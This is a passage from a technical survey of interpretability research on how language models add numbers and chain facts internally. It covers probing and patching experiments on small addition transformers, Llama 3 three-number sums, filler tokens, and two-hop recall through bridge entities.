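No interventions support Yan's four stages, so they show only when a linear probe can read information, not when the model computes or uses it. Nikankin and colleagues also found with linear probes that the result is readable at the last token from layer 16, but their finding has causal support because their patching experiments point to the same part of the network. Levy and Geva's digit circles have some causal support too, though their interventions were much less successful than their probes.

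### Small transformers trained only on addition

Researchers can give a much fuller account of a small network that only does addition. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. It saw only 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums during training, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

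For most digits of the answer, the three heads attend to three neighbouring columns. One head adds the two digits in the current column, ignoring any carry. Another detects whether the column to the right produces a carry or adds up to exactly 9, since a 9 would pass on a carry from further right. The third detects whether the column two places to the right produces a carry. The MLP then combines the three results. Removing the head that adds the current column raised the average loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to about 0.08.

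This description predicts where the network fails. For 45+55, the tens add up to 9 and the units make a carry, so the network can get the leading 1 right. For 445+555, the carry has to pass through two columns that add up to 9. The first digit of the answer then depends on the units column, which is too far away for the heads to use, and the network often gets such sums wrong. Quirke and Barez think the MLP stores the right digit for each of the 60 possible combinations of head outputs, but they did not test this by experiment.

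Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, found that a second layer solves the problem. Their networks first sort each column into one of three types: a sum of 10 or more makes a carry, a sum of 8 or less doesn't, and a sum of 9 makes one only if the column to its right does. They then work from right to left to settle the columns that add up to 9. In 445+555, the units add up to 10 and make a carry. The tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so they make carries too, and the answer starts with 1.

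The five-digit network got more than 99.999% of sums right and needed only 36 components, counting each attention head or MLP separately at each token position. All fifteen two-layer addition networks, for sums of 5 to 15 digits, used the same method. The researchers added more examples of rare carries to the training data, which may have helped.

None of the accounts of pretrained models specifies every step in this way. The small networks write one digit at a time, so they must find the carries before writing the first digit but don't need every digit at once, whereas Llama 3 writes a whole three-digit answer as one token. Llama also uses its neurons for everything else it does, so it may not add the way a small network does.

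### How training and tokenisation shape the numbers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied where periodic representations of numbers come from. They looked for spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in language models' vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. Every language model they examined had these spikes, and so did older word vectors. Even counts of how often each number appears in the training text had them, although counts can't do arithmetic.

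A spike therefore doesn't show that a model can use the remainder. Suppose some quantity averages 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, but its values for individual numbers vary by 50 in either direction. The averages produce a spike at period 2, yet knowing the quantity barely helps to predict whether a particular number is even.

Fu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read each number's remainder, and scored the probes from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). They compared models with about 300 million parameters trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. For remainders after division by 10, the probe scored 85 on the transformer and close to 0 on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had a larger spike.

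The training text also mattered. When the researchers swapped numbers between passages, so that they no longer fitted the words around them, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the original frequencies, the score fell to chance, but the spikes barely changed. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training, also lowered the score, from 85 to 72. These scores come from linear probes, but there is some evidence that the difference matters for arithmetic, since the model trained on the original text later learned to add long numbers faster than the one trained on random numbers.

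Tokenisation affected what models trained only on addition learned. Fu and colleagues used tokens of up to three digits. With numbers of up to nine digits, the models learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number, including the sum, fit in a single token, scores on these remainders stayed near chance and the representations varied between training runs. A likely reason is that longer sums force the model to work with remainders, which sums below 1,000 never require. To add 1,700 and 2,600, for example, the model has to turn 700 + 600 into 300 and a carry, which is addition with remainders after division by 1,000.

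This fits an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 small from scratch on single-token sums. The model reached 54% accuracy with new number vectors, but 100% when they gave it the pretrained model's number vectors and kept them fixed. Pretraining on ordinary text had produced a representation of numbers that training on those sums did not.

The periods also depend on the base in which numbers are written. When Fu and colleagues trained models to add in base 15 instead of base 10, the models learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance. According to the researchers, a model can split the problem into smaller ones when the base is a product of different primes, like 10 or 15, but can't split it the same way when the base is a power of 2, like 16.

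## How information moves in chains of additions

A model answering "2+5+1=" could add 2 and 5 first and store the 7, or it could combine all three digits at the end. The earliest position where it could store the 7 is at "5", where it has access to the 2 but not yet the 1.

### A test for a stored partial sum

Suppose we save the state at "5" in a run on "2+5+1=" and copy it into a run on "1+2+1=", at the position of the second digit. Without the patch, the second run should give 4. With it, the answer depends on what later positions take from the copied state:

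| What later positions take | Resulting calculation | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The partial sum, 2 + 5 | 7 + 1 | 8 |
| Only the second number, 5 | 1 + 5 + 1 | 7 |
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 |

The result also depends on the layer. Copying the state at the start of the network is the same as typing 5 in place of 2, so the answer should be 7 even if the model goes on to form partial sums. In the last layers, the answer should stay at 4 because the needed information has already reached other positions. Only the layers in between can produce an 8, so a researcher has to try them all before ruling out a partial sum.

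Even an 8 would be ambiguous, because the state at "5" could hold either a 7 or copies of both the 2 and the 5, which the last token could add later. Distinguishing these cases requires a subspace patch that changes the 7 without changing the copies of the two digits.

A different pair of prompts tests whether the second position has received any information from the first. If the copied state comes from "6+2+1=", the second digit is 2 in both prompts. The answer then stays at 4 if the state holds only the second number, but changes to 9 if it carries the partial sum or a copy of the 6.

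### Removing connections until the sum fails

Mamidanna and colleagues removed connections between positions in Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model, and checked whether it could still solve A+B+C for numbers from 0 to 100.

One of their techniques, context-aware mean ablation, replaces the state at a position with its average over prompts that have the same token there. For position *t* after the first *L* layers, the replacement is

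$$\tilde{h}_t^{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\left[h_t^{L}(x')\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *x_t* is its token at position *t*, and *x′* is a random prompt from the same task with that token in the same place. For the 5 in "2+5+1=", the average covers prompts that begin "0+5", "1+5", "2+5" and so on. The average keeps what these prompts have in common, such as the token being a 5 and the second number in a sum. It doesn't depend on the 2, so it can't encode this prompt's partial sum.

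In their other technique, attention-based peeking, the researchers use attention knockout to stop a token from attending to all but the positions they choose. They always let tokens attend to the start-of-text marker, because the model fails badly otherwise.

They applied the techniques in three steps:

1. They replaced the states after the first *L* layers with context-aware averages. The model still solved the chains when layers 0 to 14 were averaged in this way, but failed once they included layer 15.
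2. From layer 15 onwards, they let every token except the last read only itself. This did no harm.
3. They then cut off the last token from the others too, starting with the final layers. It needed access in only two layers, 15 and 16.

The resulting subgraph, called All-for-One, solved 99.5% of the A+B+C chains that the full model solved. In this subgraph, the position of B never receives information about A, so it cannot store A+B, and all the adding has to happen at the last token.

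Faithfulness was also high for A−B−C (0.995) and A+B−C (0.944). It was lower for the simpler prompt "A+B=", at 0.854, and only 0.771 for that prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. The subgraph therefore leaves out something these models use even for some two-number sums. The subgraph also fails almost completely on word problems and code.

The early layers are necessary even while the tokens "wait". When Mamidanna and colleagues instead fed the original embeddings into layer 15, or processed each token separately up to that point, the model solved none of the chains. Early layers seem to prepare each number for its role in a sum without needing information about the other numbers.

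### The heads that carry the numbers

Layers 15 and 16 contain 64 attention heads between them. Mamidanna and colleagues removed them one at a time, always choosing the head whose loss did the least damage. With only five heads left, the subgraph still got 95.5% of A+B+C chains right. Three of the five each attend from the last token to a different number:

| Head | Number it attends to |
|---|---|
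| Layer 16, head 21 | First |
| Layer 15, head 13 | Second |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Third |

In the subgraph, the first number therefore seems to arrive one layer later than the other two. This would be odd if the model added the numbers from left to right as they came in.

When the researchers repeated the procedure in the full model, the same five heads were the last to be removed. With only those five left in the two layers, accuracy was 98.8%. They also ran a knockout test on the full model, blocking the last token from attending to the rest of the sum in one layer at a time. Blocking this attention in layer 15 caused a large drop on every type of sum they tested, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two.

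Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) report nearly the same layers for Llama 3.1 8B in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*. They traced the most important connections backwards from the answer in three-number problems and found that the numbers reach "=" in layers 14 to 16.

The pattern is weaker in older models. Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J were so poor at three-number sums that Mamidanna and colleagues tested them only on two numbers. In the best subgraphs, the transfer of information could start after nine layers but then took seven or eight more. These subgraphs solved only 62% and 65% of the additions that the full models solved, and the full models got fewer than 60% right.

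### What a sufficient subgraph leaves open

These results show that Llama 3 8B can add three numbers without storing a partial sum at the second number, but not that it never stores one. The full model might form A+B at the position of B and also send A and B separately to the last token. Removing the partial sum would then not lower accuracy, just as removing one attention head may not when another can do the same job.

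The knockout test doesn't settle this either. It shows that the last token must receive some information in layers 15 and 16, but the head that attends to B could be copying B alone or A+B. Some evidence also suggests that the full model uses routes the subgraph lacks. Blocking layer 13 in the full model hurt its performance on A−B−C, but the subgraph solves those chains with no transfer in layer 13. Mamidanna and colleagues don't explain this difference.

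Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) give more evidence against an early partial sum in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They replaced one token's state at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the model finished one step before starting the next, numbers needed for later steps should stay important into deeper layers. Instead, all the tokens in their arithmetic example mattered about equally until the middle of the network. But this result only shows at what depth the numbers leave their own positions, so the last token could still receive all three at once and add them in order.

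### Single-digit chains

Researchers could use chains of single digits to test Qwen and Gemma, which Mamidanna and colleagues could not include because these models split larger numbers into separate digits. A one-digit number is a single token in those models too. Researchers could also run all 1,000 chains. However, a model has probably seen "2+5=7" many times and might recall it early, so its behaviour on single digits may not carry over to sums like 47+86+29, or the reverse.

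The closest published version of the partial-sum test uses single digits. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5 7B two-step problems such as *a* = 1 + *b* with *b* = 4 + 2, and had it give *a* without writing any steps. The partial result here is *b* = 6. A partner problem might be *a* = 3 + *b* with *b* = 2 + 2. Both answers are 7, so a model that took only *b* from the partner would answer 1 + 4 = 5, which is wrong for both problems. Merin copied states from the partner at every layer, using 1,000 pairs that the model answered correctly. The results for pairs that differ in the first digit of *b*'s sum were:

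| Position copied from the partner | How often the model gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| First digit of *b*'s sum | 90% |
| Second digit of *b*'s sum, the same in both problems | 6% |
| All five positions between *b*'s sum and the position before the answer | 0.3% |

The second row is the same kind of test as copying from "6+2+1=" into "1+2+1=". The second digit's position rarely passed on anything about the first digit, although it could have carried the sum. The last row shows that none of the five positions after the sum held *b* by itself. The model seems to read the digits directly from their own positions, and to do so late, because those positions kept affecting the answer until about layer 23 of 28.

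A further experiment gave a less clear result. Merin used pairs with the same number in the first equation, so that a finished answer copied from the partner would also count. Copying the five positions then changed the answer to the partner's in about 8% of pairs, mostly because of the "=" just before the answer. That position might hold a weak early version of the answer, or copies of the digits.

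In this model, the answer to the table at the start of this section would mostly be 7, at least for this kind of problem. This result comes from only one model, and as Merin points out, a model that has memorised the answer for each set of three digits could also read the digits late. In two-step questions about facts, the same model does store an intermediate result early, holding the unstated country at the name of a city.

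*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) had earlier found a similar result in Mistral 7B, which processes long numbers digit by digit. In questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", a probe at the last digit of a number can read the value of the whole number. But patching in the last digit's state from 9999 had the same effect as changing 5678 to 5679, so the model did not use the whole-number value that the probe could read there.

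### Partial sums at the last token

A model that brings all the digits to the last token could still add them there one at a time, in successive layers. Neither the subgraph nor Merin's patches at earlier positions can rule this out.

In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to look for intermediate results in Llama 3.2 3B. Their prompts used digits from 1 to 9 and mixed operations, as in "2+3*3=", where the model has to multiply before it adds. In 63.6% of the 4,401 problems the model solved, the intermediate result (here 9) was the top word at some layer between 16 and 27. It always reached the top after an MLP rather than after attention. Some of the matches could be copies, since in problems like "2+8/4=" the intermediate result (here 2) already appears in the prompt.

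In Pythia 12B, Polyakov and colleagues found partial sums of three numbers, both A+B and B+C, mainly at "=" and in later layers. Adding from left to right doesn't require B+C, so the partial sums may not be steps in a calculation. They might be rough early estimates of the answer, especially when the missing number is small.

Merin raises a more general problem with such readings. In "2+5+1=", a 7 read at the last token could be a step towards 8, but the probe could also be getting it by subtracting a copy of the 1 from a finished 8. Merin found this problem in Ouro 1.4B, a model that passes its state through the same layers up to four times, on word problems of the form A+B−C. Merin could read a signal for A+B just before the last digit of the answer, but could not separate it from the answer with C added back. Changing that signal altered the answer in only about 4% of pairs. Replacing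 the entire state at the end of the sentence that gave B, before the model had read C, had no effect on the answer.

Partial results do form in a model whose training encourages them. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer transformer to imitate the internal states of a model that writes out its steps. The transformer gets six extra positions for "latent thoughts" before it answers. Each step of the task multiplies the running result by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16.

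Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result at all six extra positions. After changing the second number, they could always restore the right answer by patching in a state from the original run at the start of the latent thoughts. The last number reached the answer position by a separate, direct route. With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, so even this model did not keep a full record of its steps. Its task also allows less freedom in the order of steps than ordinary addition, where the numbers can be combined in any order.

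### Adding three long numbers

Adding several long numbers brings back the problem of carries. With two numbers, the columns further right can change a column's carry only if its digits add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible pairs (10%). With three numbers, the carry coming in can be as large as 2, so the carry going out is uncertain if the digits add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19. This is true of 200 of the 1,000 possible sets of three digits (20%).

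*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that models that write one digit at a time seem to look only one column ahead. Just before Gemma and Mistral wrote the hundreds digit of a sum, linear probes could read its tens digit much better than its units digit, which they read with less than 24% accuracy in every layer. In Llama 3, which writes three digits as one token, probes could read all three.

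Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied the geometry of these sums in Qwen3 4B, using 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. They describe what the columns to the right contribute as a single decimal number, the carry potential:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

Here *r₁* is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r₂* is the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 123+392+136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry makes the answer's first digit 6.

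In the final layer, the model's states formed clusters according to the digit the model was about to write, and each cluster split into groups for carries of 0, 1 and 2. States with the same column sum lay along a path through neighbouring clusters. For a column sum of 1, the path ran through the clusters for 1, 2 and 3 as the carry rose from 0 to 2. Most errors came from states that lay between two clusters.

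Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with a small random error and then rounds the estimate down. If so, most of its mistakes should occur when Φ is close to a whole number, and they did. In their best fit, the typical error in Φ was about 0.05. With an error of that size, the chance of a wrong carry is about 42% when Φ is 1.99, about 2% when it is 1.90 and almost zero when it is 1.51.

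A model that used only the next column to the right to predict the carry would also fail mainly when Φ is near a whole number, because columns further right decide the carry in those cases. So the pattern of errors doesn't prove that the model holds a continuous estimate of Φ. Wen and colleagues also moved states along a path from one cluster towards the next and saw the output digit change. But in the final layer, moving a state from the cluster for 4 towards the cluster for 5 would probably favour 5 whether or not the direction represents a carry.

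Their evidence that the model's errors come mainly from carries is stronger. The model wrote 86% of digits correctly. When they combined a probe's reading of the column sum with the true carry, 96.0% of digits were right. Combining the true column sum with a probe's reading of the carry gave only 90.5%. Qwen3 therefore seems to add the three digits in a column quite reliably, though these experiments don't show whether it does so in one step or two.

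### Extra positions before the answer

In most of these prompts, only one or two positions come after the last number, so hardly any position except the last can work with all the numbers. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, add more such positions. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that a 2023 study found no benefit from filler in the models of the time. Ryan Greenblatt later found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, do better with filler on math problems they must answer without writing any steps. On three-step questions, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

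*Reading Between the Dots* examined what happens inside two large open models at the filler positions. Filler raised accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% in Kimi K2. The gains were smaller on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", where DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21% to 24%.

For these questions, the logit lens showed the first atomic number at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

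To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died. From the first prompt in each pair, they copied only what later positions read from its 100 dots into the second. The first prompt's correct answer then rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's predictions for the second prompt, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carried information about a particular number, which makes it unlikely that filler helps only by changing how the model approaches the question.

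So models can do useful computation at tokens before the last one. This doesn't conflict with the Llama results, because filler comes after the question and each dot can attend to all of it, whereas the "5" in "2+5+1=" can't attend to the 1. Filler placed before the question did not help. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the equations' steps at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers. With 25 dots, the steps appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. The dots therefore seem to act as extra copies of the last position. The no-filler result also suggests that a large model can form intermediate results one after another at the last token, though this evidence comes only from the logit lens.

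Filler doesn't help every model or task. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3 235B solved almost no multi-step arithmetic problems, with or without filler. On multiplication, which it usually got right, Fibonacci numbers as filler raised its accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits lowered it to nearly zero. Some kinds of filler evidently change what the model does, in addition to giving it more positions for computation.

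## How information moves in chains of facts

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and Austin is the capital of Texas. Researchers call Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, the bridge entity because it is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "Texas" and then read it back, but a model that has to answer immediately can represent Texas only in its internal states.

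### Texas first, then Austin

The obvious way for a model to answer a two-step question is to recall the two facts one after the other, in successive layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this in six Llama and Pythia models. They generated 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the first step gives John Lennon (the bridge) and the second gives Yoko Ono (the answer). They compared questions a model got right with questions it got wrong even though it could answer each step separately.

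The researchers used Patchscopes to read names from internal states. The method uses a second prompt that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, then ends with an "x". It replaces the state at "x" with one copied from the question, and the model continues the text. If the model writes about John Lennon, the copied state presumably held information about him. Patchscopes can find names that span several tokens, and it found bridges in early layers where the logit lens did not. The test was generous, because one hit among three continuations at any target layer counted as a success.

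The table shows how often each stage was detectable in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and the average layer where it first appeared.

| Stage | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge readable at the end of the first step ("Dallas") | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 |
| Information passes from there to the last token | 78%, layer 10.15 | 83%, layer 7.45 |
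| Right answer readable at the last token | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers identify Texas from "Dallas", middle layers pass this to the last token, "is", and later layers look up the capital. The model can fail if it identifies Texas too late, because the remaining layers may not store state capitals. One model's wrong answers fit this explanation. The bridge entity (Texas in this example) appeared three layers later than in its right answers, and information moved to the last token almost three layers earlier. The bridge entity's delay was much smaller in most of the other models. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

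### A second pass through the early layers

If the later layers lack the second fact, sending the bridge back to the early layers might help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. For the Dallas prompt, one such patch would work as follows:

1. Run the prompt and save the state at "Dallas" after layer 12.
2. Run the same prompt again, but replace the state at "Dallas" after layer 5 with the saved one.
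3. Let the model continue, so that the state passes through layers 6 to 12 a second time.

Back-patching at the end of the first step produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong. At the last token, it worked for 36% to 62%. Since the saved state comes from the same prompt, the patch adds no outside information.

A question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, so these rates show what the best patch can do for each question. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and some may give the right answer by luck. A useful control would count how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer, such as "Houston". Biran and colleagues point out that back-patching is not yet a practical way to improve a model, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

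### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. If a model works through the steps in order, the first bridge should become readable at the subject before the final answer becomes readable at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, the order was often the reverse:

| Steps | First bridge readable at the subject | Final answer readable at the last token | Questions where the answer came first |
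|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layer 4.61 | Layer 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | Layer 4.08 | Layer 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | Layer 5.61 | Layer 4.24 | 69.8% |

The averages are inverted only for four-step questions, but the last column shows that inversion is also common in shorter ones. That column covers only questions where both names were readable, and fewer than half of the two-step and four-step questions met that condition.

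Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related items at once, at several token positions, and that later attention layers pick out the answer. The last token might recall Austin directly from "Dallas" and "capital" while the "Dallas" position is still working out Texas. They describe the model's answer as a weighted mixture of routes. For two steps, leaving out minor routes, this gives

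$$P(\text{Austin}) \approx w_1\,P(\text{Texas} \mid \text{Dallas})\,P(\text{Austin} \mid \text{Texas}) + w_2\,P(\text{Austin} \mid \text{Dallas, capital})$$

The weights *w₁* and *w₂* measure how much the model relies on the stepwise and direct routes, respectively. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the stepwise route works in 81% of two-step questions and 66% of four-step ones, so a direct route becomes more useful as the chain gets longer.

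On this account, back-patching might instead help by bringing answer-related information from a late state into the early layers, rather than by giving the model time for a second lookup. Both explanations predict that some patches will work.

The evidence for inversion is weaker than it looks in the table. Patchscopes tends to produce common countries and cities when it reads early states, and some of these will match the right answer by chance. When Liu and colleagues tried to filter out such matches, the inversion for four-step questions remained, but one filter reduced the gap to 0.17 layers (5.93 against 5.76). In GPT-J, the only other model they tested, the first bridge came before the answer on average at every question length.

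They also tested whether the early states at the end of the prompt affect the answer, by replacing them one at a time with states from a run where noise was added to the subject. In GPT-J, disturbing these early states did more harm than disturbing the subject's states. In Llama 3 8B, it did much less. The early answer therefore seems to matter least in Llama 3 8B, the model with the clearest inversion.

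### Guessing Austin from Dallas

A model could learn a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" because texts about Dallas often mention Austin. It would then connect the two names without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. A model might also give a popular answer that fits the end of the question. Either way, it would answer correctly without combining any facts.

Biran and colleagues checked for both by deleting part of each question. For the Dallas question, the shortened prompts would be "The capital of the state is" and "The capital of Dallas is". If the model still gave the original answer to either, they dropped the question. This removed between 10% and 14% of their questions, depending on the model. But the filter would miss an association that is too weak to produce "Austin" by itself and could still help the model choose it.

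Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used a stricter control. They removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, as well as questions a model could guess. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, so the bridge is the year. The best models combined the two facts in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

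The models could therefore combine facts without these shortcuts, but their success depended heavily on the kind of bridge. They also formed a readable bridge more often on the types of question they answered well. The kind of bridge may matter because training text contains many facts about France but fewer about 1984, so a model gets less training in using a year as the subject of a fact.

The same model can contain both two-step recall and shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that Lindsey and colleagues found circuits for both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A correct "Austin" might therefore come partly from recalling Texas and partly from a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

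### Invented facts that models fail to combine

Balesni and colleagues avoided shortcuts from pretraining by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 693 pairs such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

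On those 243 pairs, the models answered the single questions almost perfectly. They did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In that case, Llama and Qwen gave the right city about the same probability as a city from another question.

Biran and colleagues' explanation suggests that models would do better if they stored the first fact in earlier layers than the second. Balesni and colleagues tried this by training layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, but it didn't help. If layer order were the only problem, the models would have scored well above chance from the start, because even random placement should have put about half the pairs in the right order.

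Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine two invented facts if they had appeared in the same training document or if the prompt stated them. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered more than 99% of the first steps, about 65% of the second steps and roughly 20% of the two-step questions. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered about 64% of the two-step questions correctly.

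### Making the bridge usable

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a bridge in two incompatible forms. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. If the model writes "Hay" down, the output becomes an input, but if it answers immediately, it has to use the internal output form directly.

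Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch between layers. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions that used 95% of them. The models could combine facts in new ways if the second fact had been part of a two-step question in training, even if the first had not. They failed if they had seen the second fact only on its own.

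They explain that when the model answers a single question about Hay, the lower layers have already found "Showing", so the upper layers learn only to turn it into an output. In a two-step question, the model doesn't represent Hay until its middle layers, so the upper layers would have to look up her birthplace, which they haven't learned to do. This may also explain why putting the second facts into later layers didn't help in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, since those layers learned from prompts that contained the word "Hay" rather than from an internal state that stood for her.

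Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles built-in back-patching. The model runs the same four layers twice, so whatever those layers learn to do with names in the first pass is also available in the second. When only the second fact had not appeared in a two-step question before, accuracy rose from near chance to 97%. When neither fact had, it reached 84%. The gains were smaller on natural-language facts, at 79% and 66% respectively.

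A simpler remedy is to change the training data. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added examples in which the bridge is both the input and the output. If the bridge were "Hay", the model would learn to answer "Hay" with "Hay". Small models trained from scratch on only separate facts and these added examples could then answer two-step questions almost perfectly in the simplest setting. Accuracy fell as the researchers added more types of relation.

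But these models may not have looked up the second fact. Training might, for example, make "Texas" raise the scores of both "Texas" and "Austin", and make "Dallas" raise the score of "Texas". Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified one-layer model, training favours solutions in which these two patterns share structure, so "Dallas" also raises the score of "Austin". The word "capital" then rules out "Texas", and the model answers correctly through a direct link between Dallas and Austin that was never in its training data.

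Lin and colleagues found signs of the same effect in larger pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts and then left the first relation out of the question, as in "The capital of Dallas is". Fine-tuning that helped a model answer the full question also raised the probability of the right answer to the shortened one. So removing every text that mentions two names together may not remove every shortcut, because a model can build a direct link from separate facts.

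*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the strongest causal evidence that the form of the bridge matters. Shi fine-tuned three models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, then asked two-step questions, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. The models could state the new fact but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly. In most cases, their internal representation of the phrase "the country of citizenship of" the person was still more similar to the old country than to the new one.

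Replacing the state at the end of that phrase with the original model's state for the new country raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. Using the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the model could perform the second step when given a suitable bridge.

Shi then added this requirement to training. If *h* is the state at the end of the phrase and *e* is the original model's state when it reads "This is about Japan", the extra penalty is

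$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

The penalty is zero when the phrase produces the same state as the name. Training with it, and with a second penalty that protects facts about other people, raised accuracy on the two-step questions to 62–71%. The original models scored 51–54% on the same questions with unchanged facts. Pulling the state towards the model's output vector for "Japan" instead gave only 22–23%, so a state that makes the model output the right word isn't enough for it to answer two-step questions reliably.

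Shi's method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49% on Balesni and colleagues' test with one invented fact and one real one. The model had always learned the second fact in these tests during pretraining, so the results don't show whether the method would help a model combine two invented facts.

### Two, three and four steps in larger models

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions that required chaining facts over two to four steps. The amount of training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

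Large pretrained models have improved at this. Ryan Greenblatt tested them on chains of real facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. He chose questions where always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%, and he tried to avoid familiar pairings.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
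| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler tokens after the question. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so newer models were not always better.

Many of these questions pass through a number or a year, the kind of bridge on which the best models failed in Yang and colleagues' test. The two sets of questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but models can evidently answer some questions that have a year as the bridge. Gemini's scores are also slightly uncertain because users can't switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt prompted it to answer directly and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning could have stayed hidden.

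Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Greenblatt put lookup tables for every step into the prompt, so Opus 4.5 could find each fact in the text instead of recalling it. With the problem also repeated, the model correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

### Why Texas may appear when a partial sum does not

Llama 3 8B can add three numbers with a subgraph that moves all three to the last token without storing a partial sum first. In the same model, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge at the end of the first step in almost half of their questions. Part of this contrast probably comes from differences between the tasks.

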